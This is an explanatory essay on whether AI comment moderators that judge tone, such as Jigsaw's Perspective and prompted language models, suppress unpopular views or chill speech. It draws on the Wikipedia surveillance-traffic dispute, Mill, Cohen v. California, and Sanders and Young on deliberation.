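# Can an AI Moderator That Judges Tone Suppress Unpopular Views?

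## What does an AI moderator check when it judges tone?

An AI moderator is software that scores the comments people post on a website and then acts on the scores, or passes them to a human who does. News sites, forums and video platforms use it because they get more comments than their staff can read. Many AI moderators judge tone as well as checking for things like spam. Tone is how a person makes a point (rudely, angrily, gloomily, sarcastically or politely), as distinct from what the person claims.

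Critics worry that tone-judging software flags contrarian and pessimistic comments more often than others, and that forums that rely on it will drift towards a single opinion. Whether the critics are right depends largely on what the software measures, which varies by product. Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, released the best-known system, Perspective, in 2017. Perspective predicts how readers will react to a comment. By 2021, Jigsaw was processing about 500 million requests a day, according to the trade publication OODA Loop. Newer systems give the comment and the site's rules, written in ordinary prose, to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

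### One opinion in two tones

In a town forum where nearly everyone wants a new tram line, one member might object: "I expect the tram to lose money. The last two passenger forecasts were far too high, and we would be covering the shortfall for thirty years." In a worse mood, the same member might write: "Only an idiot would believe those passenger forecasts. This thing will bleed us for thirty years and you people are cheering it on."

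Both comments express the viewpoint that the tram will be a costly mistake, and they differ only in tone. A viewpoint here means the position a comment takes on a question. This one is unpopular, meaning that only a minority of this forum holds it, though everyone in another town might. It is also legitimate, meaning that a member can state it calmly without breaking the law or the site's rules on content. Because this test applies to the view rather than the wording, the view stays legitimate even when "idiot" breaks a rule against insults.

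A moderator that judged only tone, and judged it perfectly, would pass the calm comment and stop the heated one, and the tram sceptic could rewrite and be heard. Viafoura's *Bridging online divides*, an etiquette guide, suggests that such rewrites are usually possible. It gives as a "fun fact" that over 95% of the comments that moderators remove for personal attacks could go up after an edit. The figure comes from a company that sells comment software, and it covers the easiest kind of case, since a writer can cut an insult and keep the argument. It is much harder to cut the gloom from a prediction that something will fail. The calm tram comment is still gloomy, and a site that wanted upbeat discussions could object to it.

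Tone also depends on the reader. Stack Overflow's *The unfriendly robot* (2020) describes software that flags unwelcoming comments on the programming site, and it defines the problem as the tone the reader experiences. The company believed that most of the commenters were earnestly trying to help but came across as condescending or dismissive. (It treated bigotry and harassment as a separate category.) So the software has to predict how a stranger will react, and it can flag a comment even if the writer meant well.

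### From submission to outcome

When someone submits a comment, the site sends the text to the scoring software, sometimes with the article or the thread above it. The software returns a number, a set of numbers or a written verdict. If it returns a single number, the site flags the comment as breaking a rule when that number is above a set threshold. The site decides separately what to do with a flagged comment, and that decision matters at least as much to the writer as the flag. It can publish the comment anyway, hold it for a human to review, move it to where few people will scroll, block it, or send it back to the writer with advice.

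The Coral Project's *Toxic avenging* describes comment software that uses Perspective's scores. If a comment's language looks toxic, the software warns the writer, who can change the wording or post it as it stands. The writer gets only one such chance per comment, because unlimited tries would let people keep testing new wording until the software accepted it. If the score is still too high, the software holds the comment, and a human moderator makes the final decision. Moderators also see a score for every comment, which helps them choose a threshold that suits their site. The software can't reject a comment by itself, but it can delay one, and in a fast thread a comment that appears the next morning is too late to be part of the conversation.

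Other products divide decisions between software and people differently. Harvard DCE's *Yellowdig* (2025) describes a feature for course discussions that flags problem content for the people in charge and removes nothing automatically. Shepherd, a tool for video creators and bloggers, does remove comments. *Introducing Shepherd*, by Little Collie, the company that sells it, gives some invented examples. The software undoes number-for-letter swaps in a disguised "go back to your own country", matches the result with a phrase the creator has blocked, and deletes the comment. It leaves up a blunt complaint that a video was the creator's weakest in a year, and logs the reason as disagreement rather than conduct. It sends a jeer that could be banter or the start of a pile-on to the creator's queue. The company says no setting removes criticism of the work. These examples illustrate the company's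 intended rule but are no evidence of how often the software judges real comments correctly.

Sometimes the software only sorts comments. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *YouTube adds AI-powered comment filtering* that in June 2026 YouTube gave channel managers a way to group similar comments and then review, answer or delete them together. A manager who dislikes an opinion could presumably delete a whole group of comments that share it, even if the comments are polite, but the manager would make that decision, not the software.

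Sites can raise or lower the threshold at which the software flags a comment. Suppose the software gives the calm tram comment a score of 0.15 and the heated one 0.85 (both numbers are made up). With a threshold of 0.7, it flags only the heated comment. If a cautious site lowers the threshold to 0.1, the software flags both, and the calm comment becomes a false positive, meaning a comment that is flagged although it does not break the rule. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more abuse through. When the scores of harmless and abusive comments overlap, no threshold avoids both kinds of error.

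And they do overlap. Soon after Perspective's release, a user of Product Hunt, a site where people discuss new products, entered "Liberals are not stupid" and got a score of 93% toxic. The sentence insults nobody, but it contains a political group and the word "stupid", as many real insults do. The user feared accidental censorship. Someone else replied that the tool seemed better suited to helping human moderators find doubtful comments than to strict automatic moderation. This is one anecdote about an early version, and Jigsaw had years to improve on it, but it shows the failure clearly.

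That reply also points to a change in how sites use these scores. Toxicity detectors began as tools for reactive moderation, which deals with comments people have already sent. Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024) note in *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* that developers increasingly build them into proactive systems, which step in before a comment is sent. An early example is a WordPress plugin that Dunn, in *Compassionate Comments*, presented as a spell-checker for kindness. It sent each draft to Perspective and encouraged the writer to rephrase if the draft seemed rude. A mistaken score in a moderator's queue wastes a few seconds of the moderator's time, but a proactive system delivers it to the writer as a rebuke before any human can notice the mistake.

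### Classifiers trained on human ratings

Perspective is a classifier, a program that learns to sort text from examples that people have labelled. Developers collect many comments, ask people whether each one is toxic, and train a model to reproduce those answers. The model then scores comments that nobody has rated. Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017), which covered the launch, explained the score as a measure of how similar a comment is to ones that people had called toxic. The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia were the first to test Perspective.

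Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will probably make people leave the conversation. Perspective API's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online* describes the score as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic. A score of 0.8 means, roughly, that eight readers in ten would call the comment toxic, not that the comment is very rude. A comment that most people find a little rude can therefore score higher than one that a few people find vile and the rest don't understand. The software predicts these reactions without access to the rules of the site that uses it, and the site decides to treat a predicted reaction as a breach of its rules.

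The definition also covers more than tone. "Rude" and "disrespectful" describe how someone speaks, but "unreasonable" can describe what someone thinks. A rater who found opposition to the tram absurd could, in good faith, mark even the calm comment as unreasonable. A model trained on enough such ratings would learn the raters' opinion of the tram as well as their judgments of tone. The definition makes this possible, but whether it happened on any scale is an empirical question.

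For a related dataset, Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues (2020), a group that included researchers from Google and Jigsaw, had crowdworkers label about 44,000 comments as healthy or unhealthy. The workers also marked whether each comment was hostile, antagonistic or insulting, dismissive, condescending, sarcastic, or an unfair generalisation, and each label has a confidence score. Most of these are subtle qualities of tone, and a sarcastic remark, for example, may contain no rude words. But calling a generalisation unfair is a judgement about the argument. The rater needs some idea of what a fair generalisation would be, and on a contested subject people often disagree about that.

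Some raters are a publication's own moderators rather than crowdworkers. Jigsaw also trained experimental models on comments that New York Times moderators had tagged, including one that estimated how likely the paper was to reject a comment. A model like that learns the habits of one newsroom, which is presumably what the Times wanted. Another site that used the score would be judging its comments by the Times's preferences.

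Jigsaw is withdrawing Perspective in a matter of weeks. According to the notice on Jigsaw's *Perspective API*, the service stays active until December 31, 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas after February. It says that advances in AI have reduced demand for a standalone tool of this kind and that its own mission has shifted to other problems. It offers no direct help with migration, so sites that built their moderation around Perspective's scores have to find a replacement and set new thresholds.

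The definition will remain in use after the product is gone. Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, the documentation for a separate moderation service, still described toxic content in August 2026 as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable". Its "insult" category includes any "negative comment towards a person or a group of people", which, read literally, would cover "the council has handled this badly". A trained model may not apply the definition literally, since it learns from examples rather than from the documentation. But a site owner who turns on an insult filter probably doesn't expect it to affect criticism of a council.

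### Language models with a site's own rules

The usual replacement is a language model. The site's owner writes the rules in ordinary language, and the software sends them to the model with the comment. The owner can also include the article and earlier replies. The model returns a verdict and can add a reason or a suggested rewording. Nobody needs to collect thousands of ratings first. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, one participant says that customers now use a feature called "Triage by Persona", which does what Perspective did and can adapt to each community. Another participant found that an older Google model wasn't good enough for their forum and was advised to try a newer one.

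In a talk that Iyer (2024) introduced in *Transcript*, Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, argued that people are bad at content moderation and that language models could improve on current practice. The Jerusalem Post reported in *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate* that the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions at Meta, has since asked the public for comments on the use of language models in moderation.

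For the tram sceptic, the main difference is who sets the standard. Jigsaw and its raters defined "toxic" for every site that used Perspective, and each site chose only a threshold. With a prompted model, the site's owner writes the rule. Under "Do not insult other members", the model would flag the heated comment but not the calm one. "Keep the discussion constructive" is vaguer, and a model could reasonably classify a flat prediction of failure as unconstructive. The owner could also ban opposition to the tram, and the same software would enforce that rule.

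A model that reads the whole sentence and the surrounding thread is far less likely to misjudge "Liberals are not stupid". It can also give a reason for its verdict, so the writer learns more than they would from a score alone. That reason may not be what produced the verdict, but the writer can dispute it.

### Respectify

Respectify, a commercial plugin for the website software WordPress, checks for more than rude words. It analyses each comment before publication. When it finds what its makers call common ways of writing unhelpful comments, it gives the writer feedback and a chance to edit. The makers say it can keep comments on topic, avoid objectionable material, filter spam and catch dogwhistles, which are coded phrases that sound innocent to most readers but carry a message, often a bigoted one, to those who know the code. The plugin's list of changes also includes a check that scores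 the comment. Site owners can configure all of this.

Few of the checks on that list judge tone in the strict sense. Spam and relevance are not matters of tone, and the dogwhistle check is nearly the opposite of a tone rule, because it looks for what a writer means beneath polite wording. Rewriting in a calmer voice would not help someone whose phrase had triggered it. That may be right when the phrase is a disguised slur, but it is a hazard for someone who used the phrase innocently or who holds an unpopular view that bigots also hold. The makers recommend the plugin for political discussion where coded language is common, which is also where such mistakes seem most likely.

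Respectify's makers say its feedback should encourage and teach good communication and is "not meant for censorship". They hope that people will need it less as they write more. On PeerPush's *Respectify* (2026), a listing on a site for new products, a visitor asked whether the tool hides flagged comments, queues them or only marks them. The user who posted the listing replied that a coming feature would make manual action unnecessary by keeping comments out of public view unless Respectify "thinks it is okay", and that owners could tune what counts as okay. Both statements can be sincere, but a check that teaches writers who are free to ignore it becomes censorship when they aren't, so the setting each owner picks matters more than the makers' intentions.

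Ordinary software faults can stop a comment too. A recent update to the plugin fixed an error that could block comments when an owner had switched on the scoring or dogwhistle checks without the relevance check. Another fix addressed a fault that held comments for moderation when the plugin's stored copy of the article's context had stopped working. Neither fault involved a judgement of tone, but a commenter with an unpopular opinion would have had no way to know that, and might well have concluded that the plugin had stopped the comment because of that opinion.

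Few people have encountered Respectify so far. The WordPress directory's record for Respectify (2026) showed 313 downloads by April and 0 active installations, a figure the directory rounds down. Neither the WordPress page nor the PeerPush listing had any user reviews. Respectify is therefore a good example of the design, but it provides no evidence yet about the design's effects.

### A proposal on LessWrong, and the charge of censorship

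*LLMs for online discussion moderation*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, makes a fuller case for this design. The author wants online discussion to have more facts and reasoned argument and fewer epithets. Under the proposal, each site's host writes down its "community values" in a prompt, and a language model checks every draft against them. Drafts that pass are posted. If a draft fails, the model explains why, for example that it was insulting or illogical, and perhaps suggests another wording. The writer can revise and try again, or perhaps argue with the model and change its verdict. Checking for bad logic goes well beyond judging tone and raises problems of its own.

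The author mostly concedes the charge of censorship, and says the scheme is a censorship mechanism but applies only to a single site, so people who find the site too constraining can go elsewhere. The author also thinks that a host's values probably shouldn't shut down genuine disagreement, though some hosts may want to try. The freedom to leave is a decent answer for the person who leaves, but it does less for the members who stay, who may never learn what the sceptic would have told them about the tram.

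Perhaps for that reason, the author suggests two ways to let writers overrule the model. The first is "override points", which a writer can spend to publish a comment despite the model's objection. Members might receive a weekly allowance, earn points through seniority or reputation, get them as a gift from the host, or buy them. They might also earn points by posting things that the model or other readers approve of, but then people with unpopular views, who most need to override the moderator, would earn them most slowly. A flat weekly allowance avoids this problem. The second method, in which the writer stakes money on the outcome, also avoids it for those who can afford the stake. The comment goes up at once, a human moderator reviews it independently, and the writer gets the money back if the human disagrees with the model. The host would also see which comments people had paid to publish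 and why the model had objected, which is a more direct record of suspected false positives than most moderation systems produce, and could use it to revise the prompt.

The other suggestion, which the author credits to a friend, is to publish every comment. The model rates each one on separate scales, such as politeness, logic and charity towards opponents. The host sets default filters, and each reader can adjust them. Readers willing to put up with "idiot" could still see the heated tram comment, and nearly everybody would see the calm one, provided the politeness scale actually measured politeness. The defaults would matter a lot, since most readers never change them.

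One reader of the post doubted that prompts could do the job with the models of the time and proposed a cruder method that would be quick to build. It converts a set of spam and low-quality comments into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the text), averages them, and flags any new comment whose embedding is too close to the average. But an embedding reflects a text's topic as well as its tone. If many of the bad comments in the set came from angry opponents of the tram, the method could flag a polite opponent's comment because it mentions the same forecasts.

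## How does suppression by a moderator differ from a chilling effect?

A moderator suppresses a comment after someone has written it, whereas a chilling effect occurs earlier, when people silence themselves because they expect the moderator to act. When a filter catches a polite tram sceptic's comment, it leaves a record of the comment, its score, the decision and the time. No such record exists if the sceptic never wrote the comment because they expected the filter to catch it.

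Suppression happens when a moderator blocks a submitted comment, holds it or makes it less visible. In a chilling effect, people withhold or soften speech that the rules permit because they expect a penalty. They do this before the moderator acts, and they may be wrong about the penalty. A false rumour that the site blocks tram sceptics could keep them quiet as effectively as a real filter would.

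That definition covers only speech that the rules permit. If a member deletes "idiot" from a draft to avoid a flag, the rule against insults has worked as intended. If the same member also deletes the prediction that the tram will lose money, that is a chilling effect. Many real edits probably remove both kinds of speech, which makes chilling effects hard to count even with access to the drafts.

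### Loyalty oaths and the fear of error

The idea of a chilling effect comes from American law. Justice Felix Frankfurter was the first to use the word "chill" in a First Amendment case, *Wieman v. Updegraff* (1952), which concerned a loyalty oath for state employees in Oklahoma. According to the Free Speech Center, the Supreme Court developed the doctrine in several cases about measures against suspected communists. In one of them, *Baggett v. Bullitt* (1964), it struck down oaths for Washington State employees whose wording was so vague that a conscientious employee would have avoided anything they might cover. A year later, in *Dombrowski v. Pfister*, the Court recognised that a prosecution can chill speech whether or not it succeeds. A site causes a very mild version of the same problem when it holds a comment overnight and then approves it.

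Youn (2013) defines a First Amendment chilling effect as one in which a government action indirectly deters a speaker. Unlike a ban, which acts on speech directly, a chill works through the speaker's own decision. The First Amendment restrains governments and leaves private websites free to moderate, so people who apply the phrase to a comment section are describing behaviour rather than making a legal claim.

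In the classic theory, from Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), chilling effects come from the fear of punishment combined with the uncertainty of the legal process. Courts make mistakes, so people whose speech is lawful can't be sure that a court will agree. Cautious people therefore avoid saying some things that the law allows.

This account applies easily to an AI moderator, whose false positives correspond to the court's mistakes. Suppose a tram sceptic values being heard at 1 and counts a public reprimand as a loss of 4 (both numbers are made up). If the sceptic believes the chance of a mistaken flag is q, posting is worthwhile only when (1 − q) × 1 is greater than q × 4, or when q is below one in five. Because the decision depends on what the sceptic believes, a site could halve its real error rate without persuading anyone else to post if nobody heard about the improvement.

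### Conformity and the spiral of silence

The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2022) argues in *Understanding Chilling Effects* that chilling effects are mostly a matter of conformity, and calls the conventional explanation, fear of punishment, narrow and empirically weak. People who are unsure how to behave look for the social norm that applies and follow it. Sometimes they stay silent, but more often they say something that fits in better. On this view, a chilling effect produces speech as well as removing it. For example, the tram sceptic might post that the new line is exciting, with one small question about the passenger forecasts.

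Kaminski and Witnov (2015) had already drawn on social psychology in *The Conforming Effect* to argue that people under surveillance conform to what they think the group expects, even without knowing it. If that also happens under moderation, some people affected by it will honestly say in a survey that they never censor themselves. In a response to Penney, the information scientist Levy (2022) was persuaded by the move from self-censorship to conformity and valued the empirical questions it opens.

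Penney extended the conformity theory to book length in *Chilling Effects* (2025). Chen (2026), reviewing the book, associates the traditional theory with an expectation of society-wide Orwellian repression. The conformity theory seems to fit a comment section better, since the worst penalty there is usually losing a comment or an account.

The two theories make different predictions about a gentle moderator. If people censor themselves because they fear punishment, a friendly suggestion that the writer can ignore should do little harm. But if they do it to follow norms, as Penney's theory holds, the suggestion itself could chill speech by showing the writer what is normal on the site. Respectify's makers want their feedback to teach good communication. On Penney's theory, such teaching can narrow what people say even when nobody enforces it.

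A third idea, the spiral of silence, sounds similar but doesn't require a moderator. Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German pollster and political scientist, proposed it in the 1970s. In her theory, people fear isolation, so they watch which opinions seem to be gaining ground. Those who feel outnumbered go quiet. Their opinion then looks rarer than it is, which discourages others who share it from speaking.

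Penney's conformity theory overlaps with the spiral of silence, since both involve people taking cues from those around them. But Noelle-Neumann's speakers respond to how popular an opinion seems, while Penney's can also respond to a law, a surveillance programme or a website's prompt. In a forum where most members are tram sceptics but the software flags gloomy comments, the spiral of silence wouldn't quiet the sceptics, because they are the majority. The expectation of being flagged still could. In the original forum, where sceptics are few, both pressures discourage them from speaking, and switching off the moderator would relieve only one of them.

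### What happened to Wikipedia traffic after June 2013

Chilling effects are hard to demonstrate because the evidence is what people didn't do. Schauer conceded that the theory's assumptions about behaviour were probably unprovable. This difficulty has counted against plaintiffs in the Supreme Court. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a case about army surveillance of civilians, the Court refused to accept a subjective "chill" as a substitute for specific harm.

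Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for a chilling effect in Wikipedia's public view counts, which should fall if many people become afraid of surveillance. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Penney added up the monthly views, from January 2012 to August 2014, of 48 English articles that matched terrorism keywords on a Department of Homeland Security monitoring list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The total was about 81 million.

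To check that the topics worried people, Penney had 415 online workers rate them. For one question, the workers rated how likely they would be to avoid a topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average was 2.62. Penney took this as a sign of concern, though it is below the midpoint of 3.

The method, an interrupted time series, fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

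Yₜ = β₀ + β₁ × t + β₂ × Dₜ + β₃ × Pₜ + εₜ

Yₜ is the number of views in month t. Dₜ is 0 before the event and 1 after it, and Pₜ counts the months since the event. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before the event, β₂ is any sudden jump or drop, β₃ is the change in trend after it, and εₜ is the remaining noise. A chilling effect should make β₂ negative. If the effect grows with time, β₃ should be negative too.

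For all 48 articles, the model estimated an immediate drop of 995,085 monthly views, more than 30% of May's total, with no significant change in trend. But two wars in Gaza had drawn very large numbers of readers to the article on Hamas. Without that article, the drop was 693,617 views, just under 25%, and the trend changed from a rise of 41,421 views a month to a fall of 26,092. English Wikipedia as a whole also lost about 15% of its views that June, so the surveillance news could account for at most around 10 percentage points of the drop.

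Penney then compared 30 of the more privacy-sensitive articles with others that seemed unlikely to worry anyone. Traffic to the sensitive articles dropped by 26%, compared with only 2% for articles about infrastructure. Traffic to articles about domestic security agencies dropped by 19%, which is close to 26%, but that drop wasn't statistically significant and shrank to 7% after a correction for how each month's traffic depends on the previous month's.

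The study became evidence in a lawsuit against the NSA by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The government's statistical expert, Salzberg (2019), sharply criticized the study in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*. He pointed out that views of the 48 articles had peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the leaks became public. The Boston Marathon bombing that April could easily have led people to read articles about bombs. A model that allows a single break, in June, can show a significant break there even if the real turning point came earlier. Salzberg also objected that the model did not adjust for seasons, although Wikipedia traffic dips when students go on holiday.

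*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's newspaper, the Signpost, praised the study's diligence but noted that it counted only desktop views. Salzberg calculated that mobile views grew from about 12% of all views to 32% over the period, so desktop views would have fallen even if nobody was afraid. Penney's figures for Wikipedia as a whole kept rising after June, but they covered every platform, so they don't rule out the shift to mobile as the cause. When Salzberg made a rough adjustment for mobile views and extended the data to 2018, the lasting decline disappeared.

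*Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (Penney, 2019) defended pooled monthly totals as standard practice because the figures for single articles are noisy. It also showed that views of each of the four articles the raters had found most sensitive dropped in June. Salzberg replied that those articles had peaked in April as well. For one of them, on ammonium nitrate, Penney had replaced an unusually high April figure with the average of March and May, which created a May peak that was not in the real data. The suit ended in February 2023, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it, according to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*.

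Salzberg has the stronger argument against a lasting effect, although *Chilling Effects in the Digital Age* (Citizen Lab, 2026) still describes the drop as both short-term and long-term. A brief effect remains plausible. Penney describes other work in which Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a 5% fall in Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms after the leaks, and Sören Preibusch found that people changed their privacy behaviour but soon went back to normal.

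This is only indirect evidence about AI moderators. Penney measured interest in topics, and the data don't show anyone's viewpoint. The people in the study were reading and had a spy agency to worry about, while a commenter is writing and worries about a reprimand. For judging moderators, the study is mainly useful as a warning about method, because even with 81 million page views and a known date, two expert witnesses could disagree about whether anyone had been frightened during the same months.

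### One hundred sceptics and a moderation log

Suppose 100 members of the town forum think the tram will lose money, and each wants to post a comment that the site's rules allow. Forty expect trouble from the moderator and stay silent. Ten soften their comments, which then pass. The other 50 post what they intended, and the moderator blocks 15 of their comments. These numbers are invented.

| What the sceptics do | People | What readers get | What the log records |
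|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 40 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Soften the comment | 10 | A milder comment | An approval |
| Post as they wish, and pass | 35 | The full comment | An approval |
| Post as they wish, and the moderator blocks it | 15 | Nothing | A block |

Of the 100 people, 65 failed to say what they wanted to say. The moderator blocked 15 of them, and the other 50 held back by themselves. The log contains 60 comments and 15 blocks, a flag rate of 25%, so an auditor with only the log would conclude that the moderator had affected 15 people. The auditor couldn't identify the ten softened comments, since they look like any other mild comment.

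Suppose there are also 100 tram supporters, who all post exactly what they like, and the moderator blocks 25 of them. The flag rate is 25% for both sides, and the site could publish that figure as proof of fairness.

Whether the moderator is fair depends on what the missing comments would have been. The people who held back may have been those whose comments were most likely to be blocked. If the moderator would have blocked 30 of the 40 unwritten comments, and all ten of the softened ones in their original wording, then it would have blocked 55 out of 100 sceptics had everyone spoken freely, more than twice the rate for supporters. In that case, the chilling effect hid the moderator's bias, because the comments that would have revealed it were never posted.

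The observed rate can also overstate the true one. If the silent sceptics were just timid, and the moderator would have passed everything they and the softeners had in mind, its true rate for sceptics would be 15%, lower than for supporters. An observed rate of 25% is therefore compatible with any true rate from 15% to 65%. The auditor couldn't work out even that range from the log, because it has no record of the 50 people who held back.

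A change in the number of flags over time is also ambiguous. Suppose a site installs a tone filter and flags fall by half over six months. This could happen because members learned to argue politely, or because the ones who kept getting flagged gave up, some of them by leaving the site.

### Warnings, forced rewrites and hidden demotion

Some moderators act before a comment is final, and their effects are harder to classify. The Coral Project's warning, for example, is one that a writer can ignore. If the writer gives up after seeing it and the draft broke no rule, this is a chilling effect, because the site would still have accepted the comment for scoring. Unlike most chilling effects, this one can be recorded. The site could log warnings and abandoned drafts to measure how often people stop there, though some will have stopped for unrelated reasons.

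A forced rewrite, as in the LessWrong proposal, is suppression because readers never see the first version unless the writer overrules the model. How much this matters depends on what changed. A sceptic who removes "idiot" loses some emphasis, but one who changes "this will lose money" to "I hope the forecasts are right" no longer expresses the same view. A site that keeps both versions can check which happened. If the sceptic starts with the hopeful version next time, that is a chilling effect, and the log will show only a comment that passed on the first attempt.

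Hidden demotion, where a site moves a comment down the page without telling its writer, suppresses the comment without an immediate chilling effect, because nobody can fear a penalty they don't know about. Once members suspect that it happens, any of them might wonder whether a comment that drew no replies was demoted or just dull. Similarly, NSA surveillance was under way before June 2013, but ordinary readers had no reason to change their habits until it was publicized. A demoted writer who gets no replies may also decide that nobody agrees, in which case the demotion has contributed to the spiral of silence.

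### How one leads to the other, and what to do about each

Suppression is an obvious cause of chilling. When a moderator removes a comment, the member who posted it learns that similar comments may be removed, and so does everyone that member complains to. Schauer's account suggests that a vague explanation will chill more speech than a precise one. "Remove the word 'idiot'" rules out one word, whereas "keep it constructive" could apply to almost any objection. Trials on working sites are needed to measure how strongly people react to warnings and deletions.

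But a forum without a moderator has chilling effects too. Penney (2020), in *Online Abuse, Chilling Effects, and Human Rights*, argues that people who oppose anti-abuse measures for their chilling effect overlook how abuse itself chills its victims, and that laws against online harassment can lead victims to speak more. The law professor Helen Norton argues in a 2025 article, whose abstract LexBlog reprinted, that people who fear for their physical safety because of someone else's speech often speak less, or differently. Some of the 40 silent tram sceptics might be more afraid of the other members than of the software. A moderator that reliably removed jeers at sceptics could bring those people back while scaring others off, so the fair comparison is with the same forum unmoderated, where some people would also keep quiet.

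The log is the right place to start looking for suppression, because an auditor can reread the blocked comments there. An auditor can also submit pairs of comments that differ only in viewpoint and compare their scores. If the audit finds suppression, the site can retrain or replace the software, adjust the threshold, or have a person review appeals.

Evidence of chilling has to include people who didn't post. Surveys can reach them, but Penney's 2016 article notes that people tend to overstate their privacy worries compared with how they behave, and the same may be true of worries about moderation. A better test would be to ask members what they think of the tram, then switch the moderator on for a random half of them and compare how many sceptics in each half post and what they say. Fewer sceptics posting in the moderated half would suggest a chilling effect. The test would be imperfect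 because members in one half would hear about the other half's experience.

The remedies also differ. Raising the threshold without announcing it would let through some of the 15 blocked comments but wouldn't bring back the 40 people who had stopped trying. They need a reason to expect a different result, such as published examples of harsh criticism that the site allows, or successful appeals that people can see. If they stay silent because they believe they are alone in their view, an anonymous poll about the tram might help more than any change to the software.

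The order matters too. If the site promises tolerance before fixing the filter, and the 40 silent sceptics believe it and start posting, then under the less favourable assumption above the moderator will block 30 of them. Blocks on sceptics would rise from 15 to 45, and those 30 people would have good reason to ignore the site's next promise.

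## Why might a rule about tone fall harder on unpopular views?

A site can apply one tone rule to everybody and still stop a larger share of comments from one side. If tram sceptics get angry and insult people more often than tram supporters do, a rule against insults will stop a larger share of their comments even when the software makes no mistakes. If the software also mistakes some of the sceptics' calm objections for rude ones, it will stop even more. Better software can reduce those mistakes, but the sceptics would still lose more comments because they post more insults.

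### Mill on intemperate discussion

In the second chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill (1859) answered people who would allow any opinion as long as its holder expressed it temperately. He doubted that anyone could say where temperate discussion ends. If the test is whether the people under attack take offence, he argued, they will do so whenever the attack is effective, and an opponent they can't answer will seem intemperate to them if he shows any feeling. Perspective's toxicity score is uncomfortably close to that test because it predicts readers' reactions.

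Mill also complained that people wanted to stop invective and sarcasm only when they were used against the prevailing opinion. He would have had more sympathy if anyone had proposed to forbid them to both sides. A writer who used them against an unpopular opinion could expect praise for "honest zeal and righteous indignation". Holders of unpopular opinions could get a hearing only through "studied moderation of language", and lost ground if they lapsed even slightly.

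An AI moderator could do better than Victorian opinion, because software that flags "idiot" from supporters and sceptics alike applies the same rule to both sides. Mill thought that, if he had to choose, restraining abuse of the minority was more important, since abuse from the majority deters people from professing contrary opinions or listening to them. But he didn't want law or authority to restrain either side. He wanted the public to judge each case on its circumstances and never infer bad manners from the side a person took.

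Mill's account doesn't settle which side would break an even-handed rule more often. If dissenters have to be so careful, they would probably write more politely than the majority and break the rule less often. But earlier in the chapter, Mill calls the one-sided champions of unpopular truths "usually the most energetic". Both kinds of dissenter exist, and a comment section may attract more of one than the other.

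### A jacket in a Los Angeles courthouse

On April 26, 1968, Paul Robert Cohen walked along a courthouse corridor in Los Angeles wearing a jacket with the words "Fuck the Draft" on it. He threatened nobody. When he went into a courtroom, he took the jacket off and folded it over his arm. A policeman sent the judge a note suggesting that he hold Cohen in contempt. The judge declined, and the policeman arrested Cohen when he left the courtroom. Cohen got 30 days in jail for offensive conduct.

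The US Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Cohen v. California* (1971). The state could not punish Cohen for opposing the draft, so the case concerned how he expressed his opposition. Justice Harlan, writing for the majority, saw no principled way to ban only the expletive Cohen had used, since "one man's vulgarity is another's lyric". He also argued that people choose words for their emotional force as well as for the ideas they convey, and that the emotion may be the more important part of the message. "I oppose conscription" gives Cohen's position without showing how strongly he held it. "This thing will bleed us for thirty years" and "we would be covering the shortfall for thirty years" make the same forecast about the tram, but only the first shows the council that the speaker is furious.

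Critics of tone rules most need Harlan's last argument, that forbidding particular words carries a substantial risk of suppressing ideas and that governments might use such bans as a cover for suppressing unpopular views. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, called wearing the jacket an "absurd and immature antic" that was mainly conduct and hardly speech.

The decision doesn't bind private sites, and even if they treat it as an argument about manners, they have more room to make rules than its best-known lines suggest. Harlan pointed out that the California statute applied to the whole state and gave no notice of stricter standards in courthouses, so he didn't rule out narrower rules for particular places. He also left states free to ban "fighting words", personal abuse likely to provoke the hearer to violence, and noted that Cohen hadn't directed his word at anyone in the corridor. Calling other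 members idiots online is unlikely to start a fistfight, but it targets people, while "to hell with the tram" targets a policy. A site could accept most of what Harlan said and still ban the insult while allowing the curse.

### Sanders and Young on calm speech

In the 1990s the political theorists Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young objected more broadly that calm speech isn't neutral. They were criticising deliberative democracy, the theory that citizens should settle public questions by exchanging reasons. Peter Levine, who teaches civic studies, has collected the main passages of Sanders's article "Against Deliberation" (1997). Sanders argued that a demand for rational, moderate discussion implicitly shuts out impassioned or extreme talk. Citizens who are better at sounding reasonable seem to be behaving democratically before anyone has weighed what they want.

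Young (1997), in *La democracia y “el otro”*, a Spanish translation from her book *Intersecting Voices*, argued that calm passes for objectivity under the rules of deliberation, so anger, hurt and passionate concern discredit the claims that come with them. She thought that white middle-class men tended to speak in the controlled way these rules reward, and that women and racial minorities more often showed emotion and used figurative language. She also complained that the rules favoured assertive, combative speakers over tentative ones. Her criticism would therefore apply to a forum that allows cold contempt but blocks expressions of distress.

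Young later named the problem "internal exclusion". Chambers (2007) explains in *Public Reason that Speaks to People* that it affects people who are already part of a discussion, when others give their words less weight because of how they speak. Chambers takes from Young the advice not to judge a claim's soundness by how someone phrases it.

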